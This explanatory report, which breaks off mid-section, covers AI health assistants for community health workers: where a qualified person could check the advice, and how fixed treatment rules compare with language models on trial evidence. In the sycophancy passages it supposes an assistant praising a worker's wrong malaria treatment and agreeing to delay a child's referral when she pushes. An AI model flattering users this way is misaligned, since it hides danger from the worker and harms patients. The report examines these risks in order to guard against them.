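# Deploying AI health assistants through community health workers when oversight is thin

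## Community health workers, the assistants they use and who checks the advice

Community health workers (CHWs) give basic care and health advice in the communities where they live, after weeks or months of training. Many are volunteers. They visit homes, track pregnancies and vaccinations, treat a short list of common illnesses and refer anyone who needs more care to a clinic. For many rural families in Africa and South Asia, a CHW is the first health worker they meet and sometimes the only one.

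Since about 2024, governments, charities and technology companies have been giving community health workers assistants built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A worker asks a question in her own words, or writes down her plan for a patient, and the assistant replies with advice. The assistants are appealing because the workers' training is short and their supervisors are far away. But a worker with little training may not notice when the advice is wrong, and in many of these places no doctor or nurse will see it either. So besides picking a model, somebody has to choose the tasks, test the assistant on local patients, arrange for referrals and decide who can switch it off.

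### Who the workers are

India has one of the largest of these workforces, with more than 1.04 million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), according to a government factsheet reported in IANS's *Over 10.40 lakh ASHAs, 10.58 lakh Anganwadi workers strengthening rural institutions* (2026). The programme began in 2005 and recruits married village women with at least a middle school education, according to New Lines Magazine's *India's digital health push is overworking its front line women*. Each ASHA follows hundreds of cases at a time. ASHAs originally worked on maternal and child health, but the programme has since added tuberculosis, noncommunicable diseases, mental health, disease surveillance and digital record-keeping. Their short training courses add up to weeks.

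An ASHA's supervisor is the auxiliary nurse-midwife (ANM), who works from a local health centre or one of its outposts. India had more than 200,000 ANMs in 2021–22, according to IDR's *Can AI chatbots fix India's healthcare gap?*, so each supervises about five ASHAs on top of caring for her own patients. ARMMAN, an Indian maternal health nonprofit that runs a chatbot for ANMs, told IDR that the questions they ask it reflect the large populations they serve, little specialist support and infrequent refresher training.

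Rwanda's 58,000 CHWs provide more of the treatment themselves. They work in teams of four, each serving about 60 households, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a report on a visit by Bill Gates in July. In the sector he toured, the health ministry credited CHWs with up to 65% of malaria screenings and up to 82% of malaria treatments over six months. Because that sector was picked for a funder's visit, its figures may be higher than the national ones. Staff at the local health centre supervise these workers, and a protocol of preset questions guides each consultation. The protocol limits what the worker can find out, so some serious cases are referred too slowly while others are sent to the clinic unnecessarily, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025), an announcement from a global health nonprofit.

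Nigeria's community health extension workers (CHEWs) hold a three-year diploma and often run a rural clinic alone. PATH's *CHEWA* points out that they matter most where doctors are scarcest and that they often lack timely clinical information. A CHEW may officially have a supervisor, but if she is the most senior person in the clinic, she can reach that supervisor only by phone or after a long drive.

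Kenya's clinical officers, by contrast, have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, and they take histories, examine patients, diagnose and prescribe. A CHEW may have studied for as long, but her course prepares her for community health work. The difference matters because some of the best evidence on assistants comes from clinical officers. No village volunteers took part in the randomised trial of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinical officers' notes. The trial covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 clinics, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

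Such a result cannot be assumed to hold for ASHAs. An ASHA has more to learn from a correct answer than a clinical officer does, but she has fewer ways to spot a wrong one and fewer drugs and tests with which to act on either. The benefit could therefore be larger or smaller for her, or could turn into harm. The kind of worker tested is the first thing to check in any study of these tools.

### Four forms of assistant

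Assistants differ in who starts the exchange and in how much of the patient's situation reaches the model.

**A chat service** responds only when a worker asks a question. ARMMAN's WhatsApp chatbot gives ANMs guidance on high-risk pregnancies, such as when high blood pressure becomes dangerous or when bleeding calls for urgent referral. Questions outside its scope go to doctors and public health experts on ARMMAN's staff, according to IDR. ASHABot, a similar WhatsApp tool in Rajasthan, answers questions from ASHAs. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* gives the example of an ASHA who asked how much a baby of a given age should weigh. A chat service bases its advice only on what the worker types, so any danger sign the worker has missed is left out.

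**Feedback inside a medical record** reaches the worker even when she doesn't realise she has a question. At Penda Health, the Kenyan network whose clinics hosted the trial, AI Consult checks notes in the background as the clinical officer types. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a related design at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after reading the model's comments. Few village volunteers have a computer or tablet, use an electronic record and write full notes, all of which this kind of feedback requires.

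**A voice hotline** works on a basic phone without an internet connection. In the Nigerian states of Kano and Oyo, community health extension workers (CHEWs) can call a toll-free number, ask a question aloud and hear an AI-generated answer, according to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*. PATH is testing the service, called CHEWA, with the Canadian social enterprise Viamo. Because the answers are spoken, callers have no text to reread when they measure a dose.

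**A listener** transcribes the consultation. In the Rwandan trial that PATH announced in July 2025, CHWs used a version of the national record-keeping app that recorded the visit through the phone's microphone. Software turned the recording into text, and a language model used the text to produce a recommendation on referral, a list of possible diagnoses and a management plan. This was a silent trial, meaning that the model processed real consultations but nobody giving care, including the CHWs, saw its output. PATH planned for an expert panel to grade the results. A listener can pick up a detail that the mother mentioned and the worker ignored, but it also has to transcribe Kinyarwanda over crying children and other background noise.

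Some voice tools give no advice. UNDP's *Designing AI for Equity* describes one on U-WIN, India's vaccination platform, where health workers in seven pilot districts speak the details of a vaccination and the software fills in the record. A mistake in the record can still do harm, but the worker knows what she said and can check the screen against it.

### Where a qualified person could step in

Suppose a CHW visits a two-year-old boy at home one evening. He has had a fever for two days and is breathing fast, and she cannot tell whether he has malaria, pneumonia or both. Last Mile Health, a nonprofit that works with African governments on community health, uses this diagnostic problem to explain why CHWs want help. The CHW types a question into a chat assistant, reads the answer and acts on it. A qualified person could step in at five points between her question and the boy's treatment.

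1. Before anyone asks anything, clinicians can settle what the assistant draws on. ARMMAN built its chatbot on government-approved guidelines and its own training material, and state health authorities reviewed it before launch.
2. Before the worker gets the answer, a clinician can read it. Ethiopia's HEP Assist does this through a call centre. CHWs phone clinical supervisors, who consult an AI tool trained on health ministry protocols and talk the caller through the decision.
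3. Before the boy gets any medicine, someone senior can check the plan. In the Kano study a medical officer also saw each patient and was in charge of the care, according to the trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*
4. After the visit, a reviewer can read the conversation. ARMMAN's experts read all of the first 500 queries in the initial rollout and now read 5% of queries each month, IDR reports.
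5. If the boy reaches a clinic, the staff there can examine him afresh.

Thin oversight means that most advice reaches patients without a qualified person reviewing it beforehand or soon after. The boy's case fits if experts approved the guidelines in advance and read a sample of conversations later, but nobody checked the advice in between. At a 5% sampling rate, reviewers never see 19 of every 20 answers. If a reviewer does read the boy's conversation, it may be weeks later, after the fever has resolved or killed him, when the review can only improve future answers.

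Oversight also tends to thin as a programme grows. ARMMAN reviewed a smaller share of queries once the early ones had gone well, which is reasonable, since reviewing them all would take a great many doctors. Last Mile Health now plans to give HEP Assist directly to at least 1,800 CHWs, without call agents. The call centre's record looks good so far, with over 6,700 consultations by March 2026 and a 90% resolution rate. But "resolution" there means that the caller got the guidance she asked for, and a human supervisor backed every call, so the rate doesn't show how well the tool will work once the supervisor is gone.

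### Four ways the advice can fail the child

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used for. Suppose the boy's signs are three times as common in feverish children with malaria as in feverish children without it. Where 5% of feverish children have malaria, Bayes' rule puts his chance of having it at about 14% before any test. Where 70% have it, his chance is about 88%. These numbers are illustrative, but malaria's share of cases does vary widely between places. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said in January that malaria makes up around 70% of the cases the country's CHWs handle (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). An answer that suits a child in London could be badly wrong in Kigali, and one that suits a child in Kigali could be wrong in a district or season with little malaria.

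Language also changes. The team behind Disha Didi, a reproductive health chatbot for Indian girls, could not keep up with all the words its users had for menstruation. As a result, "the bot often ended up giving wrong responses", a staff member told IDR.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, or to miss what the machine did not mention. Suppose the reply to the CHW covers the malaria test and how to bring down the fever but leaves out counting the boy's breaths. She was trained to count them, but the answer is fluent and looks complete, so she doesn't, and the pneumonia goes unnoticed. It is hard to say how common this is among CHWs. In a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of a little over 200 people in 12 countries, cited by Last Mile Health, one in six CHWs did not feel confident about when to question or override an AI recommendation,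 and half had received very brief training in AI or none. But the survey measured confidence, and people who feel sure of their own judgement can also defer to a machine.

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with or reassure the user when the facts call for disagreement. Here the mistake starts with the worker, who distrusts the boy's negative malaria test, gives him malaria tablets anyway and writes to the assistant that this should be enough until the weekend. A good supervisor would stop her and ask about his breathing. A sycophantic assistant would reply that she has done well and add some advice about fluids. That would leave her more certain than before, which may be worse than having nobody to ask.

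**A missing escalation path** can make correct advice useless. An escalation path is the route by which a case or question reaches someone able to deal with it, including transport and care on arrival. Suppose the assistant tells the CHW to get the boy to a hospital that night, but it is nine o'clock, the family has no vehicle, and the nearest health centre has closed or run out of the drug he needs. A better model would not solve any of these problems. Escalating a question can fail too. Disha Didi first passed unresolved queries to a counsellor over chat, but the girl had often gone by the time the counsellor came online. Its makers replaced the chat with a live helpline open from 7am to 7pm, which would be closed when the boy's mother needed it.

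These problems need different tests. A team can find distribution shift and sycophancy by testing the model alone on realistic local cases, including some in which the user is mistaken. Finding automation bias requires watching real workers use the tool, and finding a missing escalation path requires following patients to see where they end up.

### How far rollout had gone by late 2026

Funders have committed large sums to AI tools, but only some of the money will go to CHWs, and the published counts of users are small. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that gains from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. In May the foundation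 and the AI company Anthropic had announced a four-year, $200 million partnership, the largest part of which is for health in poorer countries. Anthropic's share consists of credits for its Claude models and help from its technical staff (Quartz, 2026).

The best-known programme is Horizon 1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). That comes to $50,000 a clinic, some of it in kind. GeekWire reported that the tools are meant to help with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and to provide medical information in local languages. Gates named Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries. In July, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a list of the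 projects the foundation funds in the country, still described a pilot that "plans to deploy" its tools, and gave no number of clinics reached. Rwanda wants decision support for all of its CHWs, but the target counts clinics, so the programme could meet it without giving an assistant to a single village volunteer.

Rwanda has some of the groundwork. The government is rolling out the electronic record that the listener trial used, and the Gates Foundation has pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for a national centre to help AI projects expand.

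India has more tools in daily use, and they spread state by state and often district by district. ARMMAN's chatbot has gone furthest among those with a published reach. It was active in three districts of Uttar Pradesh when ARMMAN won support from Google's charitable arm to extend it to more than 10,000 ANMs, and it now operates in 31 districts of Uttar Pradesh, Telangana and Maharashtra. Its users are nurse-midwives, though. Tools for ASHAs are mostly smaller or newer:

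- HealthVaani, a Hindi and English assistant for ASHAs, ANMs and other workers, had 801 users in six states, according to Wadhwani AI's *An AI Assistant for Frontline Health Workers*. That is fewer than one for every thousand ASHAs in the country.
- SMARThealth GPT, developed with Gates Foundation funding, is a chatbot within a pregnancy care platform on trial in rural Haryana and Telangana, as described in The George Institute's *AI for Community Health Workers in India*.
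- In Maharashtra, Thane district's health department launched an app for ASHAs with a built-in AI chatbot in March 2026, as reported by Sayyed (2026), in *Thane District Launches 'ASHA Sparsh' App*.
- In Assam, about 100 ASHAs joined a workshop to help design a voice chatbot for cervical cancer screening, according to Webindia123's *Assam ASHAs help co-design AI platform for cervical cancer screening* (2026). As of September it was still at the design stage.

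These assistants add to the apps that ASHAs already have to fill in. CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) says that expanding the technology depends on fitting it into stretched workers' routines.

Deployments elsewhere are even smaller, or are trials. HEP Assist had served over 650 Ethiopian CHWs by March 2026. Nigeria has the CHEWA hotline trial and the two clinics in Kano, and Kenya has Penda's 16 clinics. In Pakistan, the computer scientist Maryam Mustafa was still building a maternal care tool in October, according to the Gates Foundation's *How a computer scientist is using AI to save mothers’ lives*.

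AI may reach these workers mainly outside official programmes. In the Community Health Impact Coalition survey, 80% of respondents already used AI tools in their daily work. The sample was small and perhaps weighted towards workers with good phones and connections, so it can't give a reliable rate for millions of CHWs. But the programmes listed here are far too small to account for that figure, so many of the respondents were probably using general chatbots that no health ministry had tested or approved. Where that is so, the realistic alternative to a health programme's own assistant may be ChatGPT on a worker's own phone, with no oversight.

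## Choosing between a fixed decision algorithm and a language model

A fixed decision algorithm is a set of rules, on paper or on a screen, that specifies one action for a health worker to take based on signs and test results. Health programmes had such rules for treating sick children long before language models existed, and a CHW may not need a model for the most common illnesses. A programme has to decide which parts of a visit to handle with the rules and which to leave to the model.

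### How the rules for sick children work

Nurses and clinical officers use a set of charts called Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), which more than 75 low- and middle-income countries have adopted on a large scale. CHWs use a shorter version, integrated community case management (iCCM), for malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia in children aged two months to five years. With either version, the worker checks for a fixed list of signs, and each result leads to a category and an action, so she doesn't have to reason her way to a diagnosis.

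Take the two-year-old boy with fever and fast breathing, and suppose he has also had a cough for two days. If the CHW follows the order in WHO's *Caring for the Sick Child in the Community* (2019), the visit goes roughly like this:

1. She looks for danger signs. She asks whether he can drink, whether he vomits everything and whether he has had convulsions, and she checks that he is not unusually sleepy. Then she lifts his shirt to see whether his lower chest pulls inwards as he breathes in (chest indrawing).
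2. If she finds even one danger sign, she refers him urgently, whatever the later steps might show. If he also has fever, fast breathing or diarrhoea, or if the sign is chest indrawing, she starts treatment before he leaves. This is the same as the first dose she would give for home treatment, according to WHO and UNICEF's *Caring for Sick Child in the Community* (2014).
3. If she finds none, she counts his breaths for a full minute while he is calm. At his age, 40 or more counts as fast breathing, which iCCM treats as pneumonia. For a baby under one the cut-off is 50. Because he has a fever, she also does a rapid malaria test.
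4. She treats what she found: amoxicillin for fast breathing, an artemisinin-based combination for a positive malaria test, and both drugs if he has both. If he has neither, she advises his mother on caring for him at home.
5. She sees him again in three days and refers him if he is getting worse or has not improved. She also refers any child with a problem she cannot manage.

Earlier, this CHW could not tell whether the boy had malaria, pneumonia or both. Under iCCM she checks for each and treats whatever she finds, so she doesn't have to choose. Fever alone can speed up a child's breathing, so some children with a passing virus will get amoxicillin they don't need. Programmes accept this because a missed pneumonia can kill.

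The rules only help if workers follow them, and many do not when the rules are on paper. *A mixed methods protocol to evaluate the effect and cost-effectiveness* (Blanchet, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) cites an evaluation in Burkina Faso, ten years after the country introduced IMCI, in which health workers checked only 28% of children for three basic danger signs and classified only 15% correctly. It is also uncertain whether iCCM saves lives on a large scale. One modelling study estimated that it prevented nearly 5,000 deaths a year across four African countries, while a Cochrane review found no clear effect on illness or death. Both reported poor or uneven implementation, according to *Improving outcomes for children with malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia in Mozambique* (Soremekun, Källander and colleagues, 2023). Putting the rules on a phone or tablet was meant to improve implementation.

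### What the digital versions achieved

The strongest results come from ePOCT+, a tablet algorithm for children under 15 that prompts the clinician for each sign and test and then proposes diagnoses and treatments. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian clinics to the tool or to usual care. Clinical officers and nurses using ePOCT+ prescribed antibiotics at 23% of first consultations, against 70% in the other clinics. Children in the ePOCT+ clinics did no worse, with 3.7% failing to improve after a week or going into hospital unexpectedly, against 3.8% in the usual-care clinics. Nine children died in the ePOCT+ clinics and 11 in the usual-care clinics.

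The 23% may understate antibiotic prescribing with the tool, because it covers only consultations that clinicians completed on the tablet, and they reported their own prescriptions. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a systematic review, reports that outside observers also sat in on 225 consultations with children under five in each group. They saw clinicians prescribe antibiotics at 37% of visits in ePOCT+ clinics and 76% in the others, so the rate was still about half as high with the tool. Clinicians assessed 46% of the most important signs and symptoms with the tool and 26% without it, so they skipped more than half even when the tablet prompted them.

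Besides the software, the clinics received pulse oximeters, haemoglobin tests, a blood test for inflammation, and visits from mentors every two to three months. Tan and colleagues list several countries where similar algorithms reduced antibiotic use less or not at all, and suggest that the extra tests and mentoring may explain part of the difference. We therefore can't assume that a CHW who receives only an app would reduce antibiotic use as much as the Tanzanian clinics did.

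*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) tested ePOCT+ with nurses at 32 health centres in Rwanda, divided into two groups by geography rather than at random. The antibiotic prescribing rate was 24.5% with the tool and 70.5% without it. Recovery rates were similar, but severe outcomes, mostly hospital stays that the nurse had not arranged, affected 0.66% of children with the tool and 0.36% without. The researchers suspect that the first group's patients were sicker to begin with, because severe outcomes did not rise significantly when the other centres later adopted ePOCT+. But the rate at those centres still rose from 0.36% to 0.58%, and each figure reflects fewer than 30 children with severe outcomes, so the trial does not rule out a small increase in serious harm.

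Burkina Faso's electronic consultation register follows IMCI more closely. The clinician answers set questions and does a malaria test, and the tablet then lists every classification that applies, with its treatment and any need for referral (*Large-scale implementation of electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)*). *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI* (Sarrassat, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the register in nurse-run clinics as districts received it in random order. Nurses with the register completed 95% of the danger-sign checks, against 34% without it, and classified 79% of children correctly, against 73%. But the rate of correct prescriptions, judged against the nurses' own classifications, was about the same in both groups, at 77% and 78%. Supplies may be part of the reason, because amoxicillin was in stock on 74% of visits to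 clinics with the register and 90% of visits to the others. The observers announced their visits a day ahead, which could have made both groups look better than usual.

All those workers were nurses or clinical officers, and the evidence from CHWs is weaker. In Mozambique, the inSCALE project gave CHWs smartphones with decision algorithms, reporting forms and messages. Soremekun and colleagues randomised 12 districts and, 18 months later, asked parents what treatment their sick children had received. After adjustment for differences between the districts, appropriate treatment was 26% more likely where CHWs had the phones, but the gain came from public health facilities. Among children whose parents went first to a CHW, the adjusted difference was 4% and could easily have been due to chance. Decision algorithms also cannot fix drug shortages, and more than half of the CHWs had run out of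 at least one essential drug in the previous three months.

The sister trial in Uganda provides less evidence about algorithms, because its phones provided free calls, weekly reports and supportive messages but did not guide the consultation. Källander, Soremekun and colleagues (2023), in *Improving community health worker treatment for malaria, diarrhoea, and pneumonia in Uganda*, found that appropriate treatment was about 10% more likely in areas with the phones, but again could not attribute the gain to CHWs. However, only 4.6% of CHWs in the phone group quit, compared with 7.8% in the control group. Contact with supervisors may have helped retain CHWs even where clinical care did not change.

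The closest match to the AI health assistants now being introduced is Rwanda's community screening tool, which runs on CHWs' smartphones inside the national record-keeping app and covers malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis. *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers-led digital integrated diseases screening* (Ngabonziza, Suleiman and colleagues) compared four months of the tool's use in 2024 with the same months of paper-based care in 2023. CHWs referred 59.2% of patients when they used paper and 44.9% when they used the tool, a relative fall of 24%.

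That figure partly reflects one district, Rwamagana, where referrals fell from 80% of patients to 33%. In the other four districts, they fell from about 55% to 47%, a relative drop of 16%. The study also compared 3,060 patients of selected CHWs with 33,266 patients of the wider workforce. And fewer referrals are good only if the patients who stayed at home were safe there. The tool's rules sent people with tuberculosis symptoms to a health facility for testing, yet the results count 318 of the 431 people it flagged for tuberculosis as managed in the community. If those people were never tested, part of the fall in referrals was a failure. Ngabonziza and colleagues report no evidence of harm among patients who stayed in the community, but they had no follow-up data that could have revealed it.

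| Study | Workers | Use of the tool | Whether use lasted | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, Tanzania | Clinical officers and nurses | 17,985 of 23,593 consultations (76%) | Antibiotic prescribing appeared to keep falling over 11 months | Measured after a week |
| Kulinkina and colleagues, Rwanda | Nurses | 23,245 of 32,574 new consultations (71%) | Steady at 75% over ten months in the first 16 centres | Measured after a week, but 30% of families lost to follow-up |
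| Sarrassat and colleagues, Burkina Faso | Nurses | 674 of 694 observed consultations (97%) | Known only for days when observers visited | Not measured |
| Soremekun and colleagues, Mozambique | CHWs | Measured by CHW, not by consultation | At 18 months, 68% had a working app and 45% had sent a report in the past four weeks | Parents reported illness and treatment, not recovery |
| Källander and colleagues, Uganda | CHWs | 1,275 CHWs in the phone group; no algorithm | After about 17 months, 83% had a working phone and 38% had sent a report in the past four weeks | Parents reported illness and treatment, not recovery |
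| Ngabonziza and colleagues, Rwanda | CHWs | 3,060 patients, seen by 600 CHWs | Study lasted four months | Not measured |

Only the two ePOCT+ trials measured whether treated children got better, and neither had CHWs use the tool. So a programme that chooses fixed rules for its CHWs relies partly on evidence from nurses, as it would with a language model.

### What protects patients, and what the rules leave out

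Still, there are good reasons to trust a fixed algorithm with a sick child when nobody will check the advice. It covers a few illnesses that CHWs have the training and drugs to treat, and refers most other problems to a clinic. It also has the CHW check for danger signs first. In the Rwandan tool, she cannot skip ahead to the treatment screen, so she cannot go straight from a positive malaria test to treatment without checking for convulsions.

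People can also inspect the rules. In Tanzania, clinical experts, including health ministry appointees, made the final decision on what ePOCT+ would recommend. If a child dies, a reviewer can enter the same signs again and see the same recommendation, then work out whether the rule was wrong or the worker entered something incorrectly. A language model may answer differently when a worker rephrases her question or the supplier updates the model, and nobody can read all its possible answers in advance. None of the trials tested these features separately, so the case for them rests on how the tools work rather than on a measured reduction in deaths.

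An algorithm can give the wrong advice if the worker enters the wrong data. If the CHW counts 36 breaths when the boy took 46, the tool will not recommend the amoxicillin he needs. Fixed logic can also frustrate workers. Of the 600 CHWs in the Rwandan study, 32% complained of rigid or missing features and 24% had trouble correcting entries or opening reports. Most still liked the tool, and 94% said it saved time compared with paper.

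Entering data is another burden. Some clinicians using ePOCT+ had to record the same patient on the tablet, in an electronic record and on paper, which probably helps to explain why they did not use the tool in about a quarter of consultations. Kulinkina and colleagues found that nurses rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses it proposed, and that about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were ones it had not recommended. Fewer than half of the CHWs in the inSCALE trials were still sending reports by the end. Software faults and poor connections contributed to this in Uganda, and both would also affect a language model on the same phones.

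A fixed algorithm's narrow scope protects patients but also leaves many of them out. More than half of the Rwandan patients, 1,627 of 3,060, fell under "general assessment" rather than one of the four target diseases. CHWs referred 54% of them, compared with about a third of the cases that the tool flagged for a target disease. Some of those general cases surely needed a clinic, but CHWs may have referred others because they had no rule to follow. A language model has the most to offer in these general cases, but CHWs also have the least to check its advice against.

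### WHO's condition on scope of practice

WHO's 2019 guideline on digital health recommends decision support on health workers' mobile devices only for tasks already within the worker's scope of practice. The evidence behind the recommendation ranged from very low to moderate certainty, and some of it showed no effect.

The requirement to stay within a CHW's scope predates today's assistants, but it matters more for them. A fixed algorithm stays within that scope because its designers left everything else out, while a general language model has no such limit. In Rwanda, for example, CHWs may treat uncomplicated pneumonia in a child under five but not in a six-year-old. A model could give sound medical advice on treating the six-year-old and still lead the CHW to do something she is neither trained nor permitted to do. An instruction in the model's settings to stay within scope will help,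 but the team needs to test whether the model still follows it when a worried CHW keeps asking for help beyond that scope.

The scope also differs between countries and kinds of worker. A programme has to write down what its own workers may assess, treat and dispense before it configures the software. If a task is missing from that list, the ministry should decide whether to add it, along with the training and drugs it requires, rather than let the software settle the matter by default.

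### Four ways to divide the work

A programme that wants both a fixed algorithm and a language model can limit the model to reference questions, have it explain the algorithm's results, have it check the worker's plan, or let it advise freely.

If the model answers **reference questions only**, the CHW might ask it when a baby's next vaccine is due or how to store malaria tests, while the algorithm decides the boy's treatment. Many of these questions recur, so clinicians can check the common answers in advance, and a mistake is less likely to kill someone. This limit is hard to keep. "How much amoxicillin does a two-year-old need?" sounds like a reference question, but the answer is a treatment, and a tired worker could get through the whole visit by asking several such questions. The software should answer this kind of question with the official dosing table and open the algorithm when a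 question concerns a particular sick child, though it will fail to recognize some of these questions. This arrangement also does little for patients the algorithm doesn't cover.

When the model **explains the algorithm's output**, the rules determine the decision and the model puts it into words. The explanation could help the CHW understand why the boy needs amoxicillin even though his malaria test was positive, or help her persuade a reluctant grandmother that he must go to the clinic. Such explanations could make rigid rules easier to accept. Perhaps the Rwandan nurses would have rejected fewer diagnoses if they had understood the reasons, though their trial did not test this.

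A fluent explanation can make a wrong result more convincing. If the CHW miscounted the boy's breaths, the model will give her plausible reasons for not treating his pneumonia. She can also try to negotiate with the model. She might write that he is drinking well and ask whether the referral can wait until morning, and a sycophantic model might agree. To prevent that, the screen should keep the algorithm's instruction in view, in wording that the model cannot change.

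Some models **check a plan the worker has already made**, as AI Consult and the tool in the Kano study do. The worker has to make her own judgement before she sees any advice, and the model may catch something she forgot, such as counting the patient's breaths. A randomised trial has also tested this approach, although its users were clinical officers rather than community health workers.

Having a language model check the worker's plan suits village volunteers less well. They would have to write out their findings and plan, adding to the data entry that already puts workers off. If the model flags nothing, the worker may assume her plan is right, even when her note left out the crucial sign. A mistaken comment could also lead her to abandon a correct plan. For illnesses within iCCM, ordinary software can do much of the checking. If she enters 46 breaths a minute and no amoxicillin, a simple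 rule will catch the omission every time. The model is more useful for reading notes about problems that the rules don't cover.

The most ambitious choice is to let the model **advise freely**, from the first symptom to the treatment. It could handle a burn, a rash or an old man's swollen legs, and consider several problems at once. A CHW could describe the patient aloud instead of filling in a form. Today's best models have broad medical knowledge, and a CHW whose programme doesn't provide such open-ended advice may get it from a general chatbot.

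But this arrangement lacks the protections of a fixed algorithm. The model may never prompt the CHW to check for a danger sign she didn't mention, and its advice may go beyond what she is allowed to do. These risks are much smaller when a qualified person reads the advice before anyone acts on it, as the supervisors in Ethiopia's call centre do. A silent trial is also a safe way to test how good free-form advice would be. When oversight is thin, though, the evidence from CHWs does not yet justify letting such advice decide treatment.

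For most programmes, the sensible starting point is to use fixed rules for decisions and the model for reference questions and explanations. Using the model to check workers' plans makes sense where workers already keep full notes and a trial has included workers with similar training. A programme without a working app could keep the same division of labour by pairing a laminated iCCM chart with a reference chatbot, provided that supervisors check whether CHWs use the chart.

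### Decisions to keep with fixed rules

Some decisions are too dangerous, or too easy to write down, to leave to a model's judgement:

- whether a danger sign requires urgent referral, and what treatment to give before the patient leaves
- the breathing rate that counts as fast at each age
- whether a test result calls for malaria treatment
- which drug to give, at what dose and for how long
- which patients and illnesses the worker may not treat
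- when to see the child again, and what should trigger a referral at that visit

The model can still add caution. Suppose the boy passes every danger-sign check, but his mother mentions that he swallowed some kerosene yesterday. The model might identify this as a reason for urgent care, even though the pneumonia rules don't include it. A programme can allow the model to suggest referrals that the algorithm did not call for, while forbidding it to cancel or delay any that the algorithm did.

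A model that is too cautious could cause unnecessary referrals. Rwanda's CHWs were referring 59% of their patients before the screening tool was introduced, and such a model could push the figure back up. Families would pay for journeys they didn't need, and some might ignore the next referral. The programme should therefore count the referrals the model adds and ask the clinics how many were necessary. If very few were, it should narrow the list of reasons for which the model may suggest a referral.

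Fixed rules need maintenance too. If a drug stops working or the ministry changes a dose, an outdated algorithm will make the same mistake for every child until someone corrects it. A named clinician should be responsible for the rules, record each change and re-test the whole set before sending it to the phones. The explanations need updating at the same time, or the model may give the CHW reasons for a treatment that the algorithm no longer recommends.

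## Testing the model on local patients, languages and seasons

Once a programme has chosen the model's tasks, it has to test how well the model does them for its own workers and patients. Exam scores won't show this, because exam questions are typed, usually in English, and include every fact the answer needs, while a CHW may give only half the facts, speaking into a phone with a child crying nearby.

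### Where local cases differ from test cases

Distribution shift has several sources, and a model may handle some but not others. The mix of diseases and the available drugs and tests vary between districts and change with the rainy season. Workers speak languages that made up little of the model's training data, and they leave out details that a doctor would have recorded.

In the Kano study, Abaluck and colleagues wrote the model's instructions partly to stop it relying on laboratory tests. Its feedback still led the CHEWs to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection to their plans, and only one of each was positive. Those clinics had a laboratory, and the tests cost about 50 cents. For a village volunteer's patient, the same suggestion could mean a day's travel.

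Missing details in the CHEWs' notes also explain part of the problem, but not all of it. The Kano researchers replaced each CHEW's description of the patient with the physician's and generated the feedback again. The model's suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to what the physician had ordered, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's.

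The wording of a question can change the advice. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android device. It searches 87 guideline documents for the three passages closest to the question, then passes them to a small language model that writes the answer. Asked about a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the app named several suitable drugs and a list of tests. Asked about the same woman with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, it said only that she would get "an antiemetic", because the search had found a definition and a student exercise instead of the treatment section. Teaching workers the medical term would not have helped in this case, since it produced the worse answer.

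### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Health programmes encountered distribution shift before language models arrived. Google's algorithm for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had matched specialists on stored images. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

The algorithm rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that the nurses submitted in the first six months. It accepted only high-quality images, and many clinics had no room they could make dark enough for a good photograph. When it rejected an image, the nurse was required to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even if she could see nothing wrong. Slow connections also held up the queue, because each image had to be uploaded to a remote server. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours, and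 staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

A test of accuracy on good photographs would not have revealed any of these problems. A voice assistant could fail in the same places because of background noise rather than poor light. Running the model on the phone, as MAM-AI does, removes the need for a connection, but it limits the programme to a much smaller model and can be slow. MAM-AI took about 43 seconds to answer on a high-end tablet's main processor, and Ren expects the cheaper devices common in the field to take longer.

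### What 7,143 questions from Rwandan CHWs showed

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test built on CHWs' own questions. The study recruited 101 CHWs in four districts of Rwanda and gave them phones and a day's training. Over three weeks they recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the recordings and kept 5,609. Malaria was the largest named topic, with 1,133 questions, but 1,613 fell under "other".

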